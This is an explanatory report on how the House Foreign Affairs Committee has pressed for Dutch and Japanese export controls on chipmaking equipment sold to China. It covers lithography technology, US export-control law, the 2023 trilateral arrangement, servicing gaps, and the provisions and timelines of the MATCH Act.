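# The House Foreign Affairs Committee and Dutch and Japanese export controls on chipmaking equipment

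## Chipmaking equipment, export controls and the committee's powers

The Committee on Foreign Affairs of the US House of Representatives drafts the laws under which the United States controls exports of commercial technology that also has military uses. Since 2022, much of that work has concerned chipmaking equipment, the machines and parts used to make computer chips. US policy has aimed to keep China from producing the most advanced chips, which run artificial intelligence systems and military supercomputers, and China still depends on foreign machines to make them. American companies lead in several kinds of machine, but Dutch and Japanese companies lead in others, including those China would find hardest to replace. A US ban on sales is therefore only partly effective unless the Netherlands and Japan impose similar controls. The committee has sought such controls for years, first by pressing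 for agreement and later through the MATCH Act, a 2026 bill that would compel matching controls.

### The machines and their makers

Factories build chips in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. A deposition machine lays down a thin film. A lithography machine then projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on top of the film, and an etching machine removes the material that the pattern leaves unprotected. Between steps, inspection and measurement machines check for defects and misalignment so that the factory can catch errors before adding more layers. A modern chip of the 7-nanometer class (the number names a generation of technology, and smaller is newer) goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a think tank report that argues for tighter controls.

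Three Californian companies dominate much of the market for chipmaking equipment. Applied Materials and Lam Research are the leading US makers of deposition and etching machines, and KLA leads in inspection. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with Applied Materials and Lam, and also makes the machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating. ASML of the Netherlands leads in lithography, with Nikon and Canon of Japan some way behind. Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99 percent of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

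Lithography machines differ mainly in the light they use. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the next most advanced type, send 193-nanometer light through a film of water to sharpen the image. ASML ships about 90 percent of these machines, and Nikon ships the rest. Canon sells older types.

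Immersion machines date from the mid-2000s but can still be used to make advanced chips. A factory can expose the same layer two, three or four times with slightly different patterns to print finer features than a single exposure allows. This technique, called multi-patterning, is slow and wastes wafers, but SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, used it to make the 7-nanometer chips it sold in 2022 without owning an EUV machine, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Most of the argument with the allies is therefore about immersion machines.

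These machines cannot run for long without support from their makers. Light sources burn out, parts wear, and alignment drifts enough to ruin chips. An immersion machine needs specialized maintenance roughly every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and ASML often does the work on site. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff inside Chinese factories to calibrate machines, swap parts and prevent breakdowns. Manufacturers also provide software updates and training. All of this counts as servicing, which a ban on selling new machines does not stop. According to ChinaTalk, US rules already bar KLA, Lam and Applied Materials from servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may still do so.

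### The legal tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most US export controls. Its basic tool is the license requirement, under which an exporter must apply for permission before shipping a listed item. Depending on the review policy, BIS may judge an application case by case, refuse it unless the applicant overcomes a presumption of denial, or refuse it outright under a policy of denial. A listed item can be a whole machine, a spare part, software or technical knowledge. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) specifies that it can also be the digital key that unlocks a program.

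License requirements also differ in whom they cover. A countrywide control on an item applies to every buyer in China. An end-user control applies only to certain recipients, usually companies on the Entity List, a US register of foreign organizations that BIS considers a security concern. An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. End-user and end-use controls restrict less trade, but enforcing them requires knowing who the buyer really is and what its factory makes. That can be hard to establish when a company makes advanced chips at one plant and older chips at another, and the same machine works in both.

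To extend these controls to goods made abroad, Washington has to claim that the goods are "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, the rulebook of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It has two main ways to do so. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product is covered if its share of American content exceeds a set threshold. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made with US technology, software or tools, even if they contain no American parts. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states that an item can be subject to the regulations without needing a license, a distinction that is crucial for Dutch machines.

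### A Dutch machine bound for a Chinese factory

Suppose ASML assembles an immersion machine in the Netherlands, fits it with a light source from Cymer, its subsidiary in California, and sells it to a Chinese factory for $60 million (an illustrative price, but about right for the type). The light source is an American product and stays subject to US rules wherever it goes, so BIS could require a license to send one to China as a spare. Once ASML has built the light source into the machine, the question is whether US rules also cover the machine.

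US export rules can cover a foreign-made machine because of the US parts it contains. For a sale to China, the de minimis threshold is 25 percent of the machine's price. If the light source and other controlled US parts in a $60 million machine come to $9 million, or 15 percent, the rules don't apply on this basis. At $18 million, or 30 percent, they would. Bits&Chips (2023), a Dutch trade magazine, explained that US rules had not affected ASML's machines until then because their US content was below the threshold.

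BIS can also set the threshold at zero. In late 2023 it did this for a class of older immersion machines, including ASML's least advanced model, the NXT:1980Di, when the buyer would use them to make advanced logic chips. Any amount of controlled American content then made such a machine subject to US export rules. But the zero threshold does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own control list. According to a footnote in the BIS text, Japan listed this equipment in July 2023 and the Netherlands did so on September 9, 2024. The zero threshold therefore stopped applying to the Dutch machine on that date.

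The foreign direct product rule reaches furthest. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two versions of it for chipmaking equipment. One covers a list of advanced machines going anywhere in China. The other covers a different set of equipment going to Entity List companies marked "footnote 5" for their part in advanced chip production. Under either version, one chip made in a factory that uses certain US-derived tools is enough to bring the machine under US rules. BIS presumes that any chip meets this test, because such tools are so common in chip factories. Every modern lithography machine contains chips, so the machine with $9 million of American parts is subject to US rules even though it falls below the 25 percent threshold.

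Yet ASML needs no US license to ship the machine, because the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted exporters in 33 countries from the relevant license requirements. The list, in the bureau's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, includes the Netherlands and Japan. The exemption does not cover a Chinese-owned company shipping the same machine from the Netherlands. It also does not fully cover ASML, which under the December 2024 rule would need a US license to send one of its older immersion machines to a footnote 5 buyer from a warehouse in a country outside the main US group of trusted partners.

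So the United States already claims jurisdiction over nearly any important Dutch or Japanese machine, but it has chosen to exempt exporters in those two countries. Voluntary alignment depends on this exemption, which leaves the Dutch and Japanese governments to write and enforce the rules for their own companies. To compel matching controls, the United States would withdraw the exemption, and ASML would have to satisfy both the American and Dutch governments or risk fines and the loss of American technology. BIS could withdraw the exemption by regulation, and Congress could order it to do so by statute.

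### The controls of October 2022

The need for allied help became urgent on October 7, 2022, when the Biden administration imposed the most sweeping US controls on chip technology to date. The rules targeted Chinese production of logic chips at 16 nanometers or below, and of memory chips past comparable thresholds. CSIS describes two tiers of equipment controls. Eleven types of machine useful only for advanced chips required a license for export anywhere in China, with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers. A much longer list of machines, used for both old and new chips, was restricted according to end use. SMIC could therefore still buy the general-purpose machines from American suppliers for its 28-nanometer plants, but could buy neither type for its 14-nanometer plants.

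A separate provision in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required "U.S. persons" to get a license to support the development or production of certain chips in China. It covered servicing as well as sales, at least when Americans did the servicing.

The obvious weakness was that the United States acted alone. American firms had to stop sales that foreign rivals could still make, or could learn to make, a problem trade officials call backfilling. CSIS argued that before 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies had little reason to spend billions developing machines in categories that American firms already dominated, but a Chinese market without American sellers might have given them one. CSIS guessed that China would need decades to replace the lost US equipment alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Those are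 rough judgments about how companies would behave, and a year or two looks fast for machines this complicated, but it is hard to dispute that the absence of American competitors would make investment more attractive. Lithography was a more immediate gap, since no American company sold a competing immersion machine and there were no US sales to ban.

Countries usually agree on a common control list through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers dual-use goods (civilian products with military applications). That was of no use here because the list is changed by consensus and Russia is a member. Washington instead went directly to the Dutch and Japanese governments, and in January 2023 it obtained the 2023 arrangement, an unpublished understanding that they would restrict some equipment exports. Both drafted their own measures instead of adopting the American ones, as the law firm Mayer Brown's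 *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023) noted, which left plenty of room for differences. The complaint persisted in June 2025, when the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional hearing that other countries could not be allowed to "undermine US export controls by backfilling". He also threatened unilateral action, according to Van Gerven's *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (2025).

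### What the committee can and cannot do

The committee's power over export controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority. Ed Royce, the Republican who then chaired the committee, introduced the bill with its senior Democrat, Eliot Engel, according to FreightWaves' *Lawmakers push bill to codify export control reform*. Presidents had used emergency powers to keep export controls in force since the previous statute expired in 2001. Congress passed the 2018 act as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill to which members often attach other measures.

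Bills to amend the act go to Foreign Affairs, which can rewrite them and vote on them in a session called a markup. At a markup on April 22, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) sent several of these bills to the full House, some by 44 votes to none. The corresponding Senate committee is Banking. In June 2026, a House member filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) that would have required the Commerce Department to submit its licensing standards to both Foreign Affairs and Banking.

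For oversight, the committee can hold hearings, subpoena documents and publish findings, and its chairman can write to the commerce secretary or to a foreign government. Before becoming chairman, Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, promised a 90-day review of BIS, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Foreign Affairs to Initiate Oversight Review of BIS* (2022). The report he released in December 2023 accused the agency of putting commerce ahead of national security, in passages quoted in *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

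The committee cannot change an export control by itself. BIS issues the rules, and the executive branch negotiates with the Dutch and Japanese governments. A letter from the chairman may embarrass an official or worry an ally, but it has no legal force. A bill becomes law if the House and Senate pass it and the president signs it (or Congress overrides a veto), but most bills never get that far.

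People often confuse the Foreign Affairs Committee with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which the House set up in January 2023 and which is at least as vocal on the subject. The House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023) gave the Select Committee power to investigate and recommend but expressly denied it authority to act on legislation, so its proposals have to go to standing committees such as Foreign Affairs. For example, in April 2026 the Select Committee published a report on China's chip industry that recommended passing the MATCH Act, and a week later Foreign Affairs approved the bill. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation* describes both steps.

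McCaul chaired Foreign Affairs from January 2023, the month of the 2023 arrangement, until January 2025. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, has chaired it since. McCaul stayed on the committee as chairman emeritus, and *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, 2026) records his speech in favor of the MATCH Act.

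## The 2023 arrangement and the committee's demands under McCaul

The Biden administration at first tried to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to write their own controls on chipmaking equipment. Its October 2022 rules used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign companies from selling certain advanced chips to China, but did not apply it to chipmaking equipment, according to Swanson's *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (2023) in the New York Times.

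### The January 2023 talks

In January 2023, President Biden met separately with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, then led talks in Washington with officials from both countries, and the three governments reached an agreement on January 27. A White House spokesman confirmed the talks that day but declined to say whether there was a deal, according to Durbin and Madhani's *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (2023). Two days later, ASML said it did not know any details.

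Like American companies, the Dutch and Japanese worried that foreign competitors would take their place if they left the Chinese market. They also had to establish whether they had the legal power to act. The Wassenaar list covered lithography machines only if their light had a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometers or they could print features of 45 nanometers or less. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometers, so they did not meet the first criterion. The list's formula at the time calculated feature size by multiplying the wavelength by 0.35 and dividing by the numerical aperture of the lens, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. For a modern immersion machine, that gives 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometers, just above the 45-nanometer limit. CSIS pointed out that the formula also ignored multi-patterning.

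CSIS pointed out that European Union law lets a member state require licenses for unlisted goods that may help produce nuclear weapons or missiles, so the Dutch cabinet could act without a vote in parliament. CSIS thought American officials had stressed the link between chips and Chinese nuclear weapons partly to remind the Dutch of this power.

None of the three governments published the terms. CSIS thought all three kept quiet to avoid retaliation from China, which has often used trade restrictions to punish other countries. Rutte said only that his government communicated about such sensitive technology "in a very limited way". Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because the parties had not settled every detail.

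Sources confirmed to CSIS that the two main parts of the arrangement were that the Dutch and Japanese would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines and would stop their companies from replacing lost American sales of other equipment. CSIS inferred that the lithography restrictions probably covered immersion machines. It thought they might also cover consulting services, but called this speculative. So it was unclear from the start whether the allies had promised anything about servicing, and without a published text, outsiders cannot check whether they later broke a promise.

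### The rules that followed

In a letter to parliament on March 8, 2023, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced a national control list separate from the Wassenaar list, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The list would cover a "surgically precise" selection of the most advanced technologies, including some DUV machines. The government would judge license applications case by case to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as military ones, avoid long-term strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The government did not announce a presumption of denial, though JD Supra expected refusals for China.

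The license requirement took effect on September 1, 2023, as Dutch News' *ASML facing stricter controls on exports to China from September* (2023) reported. It covered ASML's immersion machines from the NXT:2000i onward, but not the older NXT:1980Di. It also covered some deposition machines. The government called the measure "country neutral", according to Newsday's *Dutch semiconductor machine export restrictions to come into force in September* (2023), so the rule did not name China, though it was widely understood to be aimed at sales there.

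Japan's list was longer. Its trade ministry added 23 types of equipment to its export controls on July 23, 2023, including machines for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. Japan did not name China either, but it left China out of the group of about 40 trusted countries and regions to which exporters could ship under simpler licensing.

In October 2023, BIS went further than the Dutch rule and claimed the right to restrict the older immersion machines as well, using the zero de minimis threshold. Members of the Dutch parliament objected that Washington had acted "unilaterally", according to The Next Web's *Dutch MPs criticise new US export ban on ASML chip machine* (2023). Schreinemacher told them that the cabinet did not oppose the American rule but wanted Europe to handle such questions together, according to Reuters' *Dutch lawmakers question new US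 export restrictions on ASML chip machine* (2023). The Netherlands put the older machines on its own list in September 2024 and extended its controls to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

For the older machines, the United States first claimed jurisdiction, and the Netherlands then adopted its own control, which returned the licensing decisions to The Hague. The Dutch had a choice, but "voluntary" slightly overstates their freedom, because by then one of the options was to let BIS decide.

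The December 2024 exemption for 33 allied countries was a similar bargain on a larger scale. But BIS granted it country by country and did not make it conditional on an ally matching each American control, so the Netherlands could leave servicing unrestricted without automatically losing its exemption.

### What McCaul said about the allies

McCaul appears to have made no public statement on the January deal when it became known. He issued a statement that weekend, but it followed a newspaper report about American chips in China, according to C4ISRNET's *GOP pushes tougher China dual-use sanctions, cites lax enforcement* (2023).

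McCaul raised the subject a month later, on February 28, 2023, at his first hearing as chairman. In the transcript, *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023), he commended the administration's chip controls and said he looked forward to details of its work with the Dutch and Japanese "to harmonize these controls". Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, gave few details. He testified that talks with allies about "substantially similar controls" were confidential and offered to brief staff with security clearances. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, argued for working with allies "instead of taking unilateral steps that will be less effective".

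That September, McCaul took a bipartisan delegation to the Netherlands. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ICYMI* (2023) reports that the delegation met Rutte and then talked to ASML representatives about limiting China's access to advanced chip technology. Bloomberg's *China's Top Chipmaker Appears to Have Violated Sanctions, US Congressman Says* (2023) reports that McCaul told a briefing in The Hague he would warn ASML about investing in China, which he said was "never a winning proposal" under Xi Jinping. His warning was about commercial risk, and neither account records him asking the Dutch government for a particular control.

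McCaul gave his fullest treatment of allied controls in the committee's review of BIS, which he released on December 7, 2023. The review described the January arrangement as a deal "to align export controls on advanced semiconductor equipment" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). It also explained that a shared control list may achieve little because each Wassenaar member sets its own licensing policy, so BIS can refuse a sale to China that another member then approves for its own exporter. The review recommended agreements with small groups of allies. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*, these would ideally lead to the same legal and regulatory requirements in each country.

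By April 2026 McCaul was much harsher. In a speech for the MATCH Act, published by his office, he said the first Trump administration had obtained an "ironclad" signed agreement from the Dutch and Japanese to keep the most advanced lithography machines of ASML and Tokyo Electron out of China. He said the Biden administration had "naively acted on trust" and that the allies had not followed.

This account has problems. Tokyo Electron does not make lithography machines. The committee's own 2023 review said that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had reportedly lobbied the Dutch under Trump, and it called what Biden obtained a "deal". The suggestion that the allies did nothing is also wrong, since both had written new controls by September 2023. McCaul had a stronger case when he complained that American companies had given up business that their Dutch and Japanese competitors kept.

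### What he said about US licensing

As chairman, McCaul directed most of his criticism at BIS. At the February 2023 hearing he complained that in six months it had approved licenses worth $60 billion for sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and $40 billion for sales to SMIC, though both were on the Entity List. He said BIS had refused only 8 percent of applications to supply listed Chinese companies in the first three months of 2022. Meeks replied that companies rarely apply for licenses they expect BIS to refuse, so a high approval rate is not evidence of carelessness. This is a fair objection to the percentage but a weaker answer to the dollar figures, though those don't show what the goods were either.

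In July 2023 McCaul backed the October 2022 controls but called for an update (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls*, 2023). After Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer chip made by SMIC, he and other committee chairs wrote to BIS on September 14 asking for full blocking sanctions on both companies. They also asked BIS to apply a foreign direct product rule to the two companies and all their subsidiaries, and to adopt a policy of denial (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023).

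Three weeks later, McCaul and Mike Gallagher, who chaired the Select Committee on China, wrote to Sullivan. McCaul and Gallagher (2023) made four demands: tighter final versions of the October 2022 rules, sanctions on SMIC and Huawei, licensing of cloud computing for Chinese customers, and stricter treatment of companies that BIS had been unable to inspect. They did not mention the Netherlands or Japan, even though SMIC had relied on Dutch lithography machines to make its advanced chips.

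The December review had the same emphasis. Baker McKenzie lists 13 issues from it, and only one concerns cooperation with other countries. The rest cover matters such as BIS's licensing decisions, Entity List additions and enforcement. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), McCaul wanted a policy of denial for exports to China of any item that the United States controls for national security reasons.

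McCaul continued to press BIS in 2024. At a hearing in March, Estevez told the committee that SMIC had "potentially" broken US rules by making 7-nanometer chips with American equipment it already owned, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). He would not say whether BIS was investigating. In November, McCaul wrote to him again and complained that BIS was reluctant to enforce its controls on SMIC and Huawei, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Demands Commerce's BIS Verify SMIC is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls* (2024).

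This focus is understandable, since the committee oversees BIS and has no authority over the Dutch trade ministry. But it meant that McCaul spent his chairmanship mainly trying to fix American licensing, and only later made allied controls his main explanation for China's progress.

### What stayed unmatched

Clete Willems, a former White House trade official, warned Congress about such gaps in February 2023. He said China would exploit any American restriction that the allies failed to copy. In testimony quoted in WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*, he named controls on what a country's own citizens may do, catch-all controls for tools not on any list, and limits on re-export through third countries.

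The difference that matters most for servicing is that the Dutch and Japanese did not impose on their own engineers a restriction like the one the United States placed on "U.S. persons" in October 2022. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, had recommended refusing lithography licenses partly to limit Chinese companies' ability "to repair or replace existing equipment", in a passage quoted by CSIS.

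By April 2024 Washington was pressing the Dutch to stop servicing chipmaking machines in China. Estevez was due in the Netherlands that month with an American delegation, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). ChinaTalk found in 2026, after the committee had approved the MATCH Act, that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines in Chinese factories, including machines they could no longer sell there. Neither government appears to have ended the practice since.

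Some new sales also continued. In June, van Gerven's *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (2026) reported that the Dutch only partially restrict ASML's exports of immersion machines to China. In April, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) cited reports that ASML planned to begin shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year.

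In 2026, the rules of the three countries compared roughly as follows:

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New immersion DUV machines | Makes none; claims jurisdiction over foreign ones but exempts Dutch and Japanese exporters | License required, for newer models since 2023 and older ones since 2024; some sales to China continue | License required since July 2023 |
| Other tools | Countrywide controls on advanced types; end-use and end-user controls on many others | License for listed deposition, measuring and inspection machines | License for listed machines, across most production steps |
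| Parts for installed machines | Restricted along with the machines | ASML still replaces parts in Chinese factories | Tokyo Electron still replaces parts in Chinese factories |
| Servicing at advanced Chinese factories | Barred for American toolmakers | Allowed | Allowed |

Republicans are no longer the only ones complaining about gaps in the controls. Meeks, who had warned against unilateral steps in 2023, later joined Mast in leading a letter on equipment controls. They credited the Biden administration with seeking "additional complementary controls from allies" but wrote that critical gaps persisted, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter*, from the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks.

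### What "aligned" should mean

Whether the allies are aligned depends on what alignment means. Suppose SMIC bought an immersion machine in 2022 and wants to buy another today. If alignment means controlling the same items, the Dutch have come close, because the new machine needs a license. If it means making the same licensing decisions, they may not be aligned at all. BIS might refuse the sale while the Dutch government, weighing its three aims case by case, approves it for a plant that makes older chips. Even if both refuse, SMIC can keep making advanced chips on the 2022 machine as long as ASML maintains it.

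Officials and experts have usually asked for something looser than identical rules. Estevez spoke of "substantially similar" controls. Kevin Wolf, who ran export licensing at BIS under President Obama, said in *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee* that allies with producers must agree to impose "similar controls". Because the three countries make different machines and have different laws, copying the American list word for word could burden Dutch officials with rules on products no Dutch company sells and still leave ASML's engineers free to travel.

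The controls are meant to limit Chinese chip production, so their practical effect on that production is the better test of alignment. By that test, the failure to align on servicing is more serious than any remaining difference between the control lists. But the effect is hard to measure from outside. The Netherlands could, as CSIS noted, change how it reviews license applications without publishing the change, and Congress learns of confidential talks only through briefings.

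McCaul's review cited CoCom, the Cold War body through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet Union. Each member could block another's sales, which is closer to shared decision-making than anything in the 2023 arrangement. A modern version would let Washington stop ASML from selling to SMIC, but it would also let The Hague and Tokyo veto American export licenses, including the kind McCaul criticized throughout 2023.

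## How the MATCH Act would compel allies to match US controls

The MATCH Act would in effect give the United States a veto over Dutch and Japanese sales to China, without giving the Netherlands or Japan a similar veto over American sales. Under CoCom, every member had a veto. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill in the House on April 2, 2026, with five Republican and five Democratic cosponsors. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, led a companion bill in the Senate.

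Baumgartner said he wanted to ensure that "America and our allies move in lockstep", according to the Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). In the same release, Ricketts complained that US restrictions were stronger than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last". The sponsors therefore had two aims, to deny China the machines and to stop foreign competitors from keeping business that American companies had given up. A measure that serves one aim usually serves the other, but not always. A rule that let both American and Dutch engineers maintain SMIC's machines would be fair to American companies but would not slow SMIC down.

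### The timetable

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) gives most of the work to the head of BIS and the secretary of state, who must act jointly and coordinate with the secretaries of energy and defense. The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law, assumed here for illustration to be January 1, 2027.

The two officials must start talks with the allies at once and ask each one for countrywide controls on the most important equipment. They must also seek a policy of denial for exports to China's most important chip factories and for servicing there. By March 2, 60 days after enactment, they must send Congress a list of this equipment and these factories. By April 1, 90 days after enactment, they must brief the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees on the talks, on incentives that might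 persuade the allies, and on which countries have not yet agreed.

The main deadline is May 31, day 150. By then the United States must tighten its own rules, whatever the allies have done. Its countrywide controls must cover every American-made machine on the list, and it must impose "comprehensive" restrictions on the listed factories. The bill does not define "comprehensive". American toolmakers could lose sales that are still legal, such as those of some machines for older chips.

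On the same day, the officials must either certify that all the allied countries have matched the controls or give Congress a list of those that have not. Without the certification, they must issue regulations that do three things:

- place countrywide controls on the key equipment and components that the listed countries export;
- require a US license for all servicing at the listed factories, with a policy of denial;
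- prohibit exports from the listed countries to those factories of anything the United States can bring under its rules.

Baumgartner's office described this as applying the foreign direct product rule, but the bill leaves the method open. The officials could claim jurisdiction over an ASML machine directly or restrict the use of an American component inside it, such as the Cymer light source.

Because one certification covers all the allies, a single holdout could affect the others. If Japan matched the controls and the Netherlands did not, the export restrictions would apply only to the Netherlands, but the servicing requirement has no such limit. Read literally, it would require Tokyo Electron's engineers to get US licenses because of a Dutch decision, at least until the officials used their power to release Japan.

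The officials can extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, or until August 29 in this example. The secretaries of defense and energy must agree. The officials must certify that the delay serves national security despite the risk of Chinese stockpiling, and that an allied government is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to adopt equivalent controls. The bill contains no further waiver.

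If an ally complies later, the officials may lift the US controls on its exports. If they then find that the ally has materially weakened its rules, they must restore the US controls within 60 days. The act expires after five years, on January 1, 2032 in this example. ChinaTalk described the resulting controls as "almost immutable", and Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* said that only Congress could relax them. Unless Congress removes the expiry date, both descriptions hold for five years at most.

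### What the definitions cover

The bill defines an "allied supplier country" as any country that produces the covered equipment, except those it treats as adversaries. It does not name the Netherlands or Japan. Components count as equipment, so the definition could also cover Germany, where Zeiss makes the lenses for ASML's machines.

The widest term is "applicable item", which means anything that is or can be made subject to US export rules. It includes a foreign product with "more than zero percent" controlled American content, instead of the ordinary 25 percent. One controlled part worth $600 would be enough to make a $60 million Dutch machine an applicable item. Chips presumably made with US technology would also be enough.

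Covered equipment is a narrower category, limited to machines and components that no adversary country makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The officials would decide which products meet this test, but the bill includes some from the start, among them all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". (Overlay is how accurately a machine aligns one chip layer with the next.) ASML's oldest immersion model would therefore face the same countrywide control as its newest.

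A factory in China can be a "covered facility" because of what it makes or because of its ties to certain companies. Any factory that makes advanced chips is covered, apart from certain foreign-owned ones. So is any factory that belongs to SMIC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese equipment company, even if it makes only older chips. The bill as introduced also covers factories that such companies have ever owned, and those of their partners in joint ventures or research agreements. Covering factories by company largely avoids the difficulty of establishing what each SMIC plant produces, but it also restricts a great deal of ordinary chipmaking.

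"Servicing" covers remote help as well as site visits, and includes installation, diagnostics and sharing good maintenance practices. ASML could not avoid the restriction by having an engineer in the Netherlands talk a Chinese technician through a repair.

### Two factories

One example is an immersion machine that SMIC bought from ASML in 2022 and still uses. The machine is an applicable item, and the factory is covered because SMIC owns it. If the Dutch government had not matched the US controls by the deadline, ASML would need a US license to recalibrate the machine or update its software, and BIS would deny the license. A separate prohibition would stop ASML from sending parts from the Netherlands. SMIC could keep running the machine, but only with its own engineers and whatever parts it could find elsewhere.

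If the Dutch government did match the controls, the result for SMIC would be much the same, because ASML would still have to stop servicing SMIC's machines. The refusals would come from the Dutch government instead of the US government, and ASML would answer to one government instead of two.

The countrywide controls would not apply, for example, to exports to a memory factory in China that a South Korean company owns and operates, if the factory existed on the day of enactment. Producing advanced chips would not make it a covered facility either. ASML could sell it a new immersion machine that it could not sell to SMIC. The exemption lasts only while the factory is foreign-owned, so it would end if the company sold the factory to a Chinese buyer. It would not cover a second factory that the company built later. The bill leaves unclear whether an extension to the old factory counts as part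 of it.

The bill as introduced exempts such a factory from the countrywide controls, but the exemption mentions only exports and may not cover servicing. The clause on joint ventures and research agreements is separate from the exemption, so the South Korean company could lose its protection by signing a research agreement with SMIC.

### The version the committee approved

On April 22, less than three weeks after Baumgartner introduced the bill, the committee approved a revised version by 36 votes to 8. It worked from Baumgartner's replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which kept the bill's basic structure but gave the allies more time and loosened several rules. The Senate bill stayed closer to the original.

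| | House bill as introduced | House substitute as filed | Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of equipment and factories | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 60 |
| Report to Congress on the talks | Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 90 |
| Deadline for allies to match | Day 150 | Day 240 | Day 150 |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Export licenses | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Policy of denial |
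| Servicing at covered factories | License, with a policy of denial | License, with no clear review policy | License, with a policy of denial |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years | No expiry among its main provisions |

The change on servicing matters most for the machine in SMIC's factory. Under the substitute, ASML would still need a US license to work on it, but BIS would no longer have to refuse one. The substitute kept the ban on sending parts from a country that had not matched the controls. ASML might therefore get permission to recalibrate the machine but still be unable to replace a worn part with one from the Netherlands.

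The substitute also covers fewer factories. It no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, and it drops the language on past owners and research partners. A Hua Hong factory would still be covered if it made advanced chips. The substitute still covers SMIC by referring to an earlier law that bars federal agencies from buying products with chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC. It no longer names immersion machines either, but it covers them through entries on the US control list.

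Other changes made the bill tougher, or at least harder to evade. Under the substitute, an ally can lose its release from US controls because of how it handles license applications, even if its written rules stay the same. The Netherlands, for example, could lose its release if it kept its license requirement but quietly approved the sales. The substitute also lists withdrawing allied countries' existing exemptions as one way to impose the controls, and it requires BIS to write to the heads of the foreign toolmakers about the penalties for violations.

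It also suggests using General Prohibition 10, an existing US rule against dealing in or servicing an item when one knows that a violation has occurred in connection with it. If BIS concluded that SMIC had illegally used a machine to make advanced chips, servicing that machine could also be a violation. Unlike a general license requirement, this approach would require BIS to have evidence about the particular machine.

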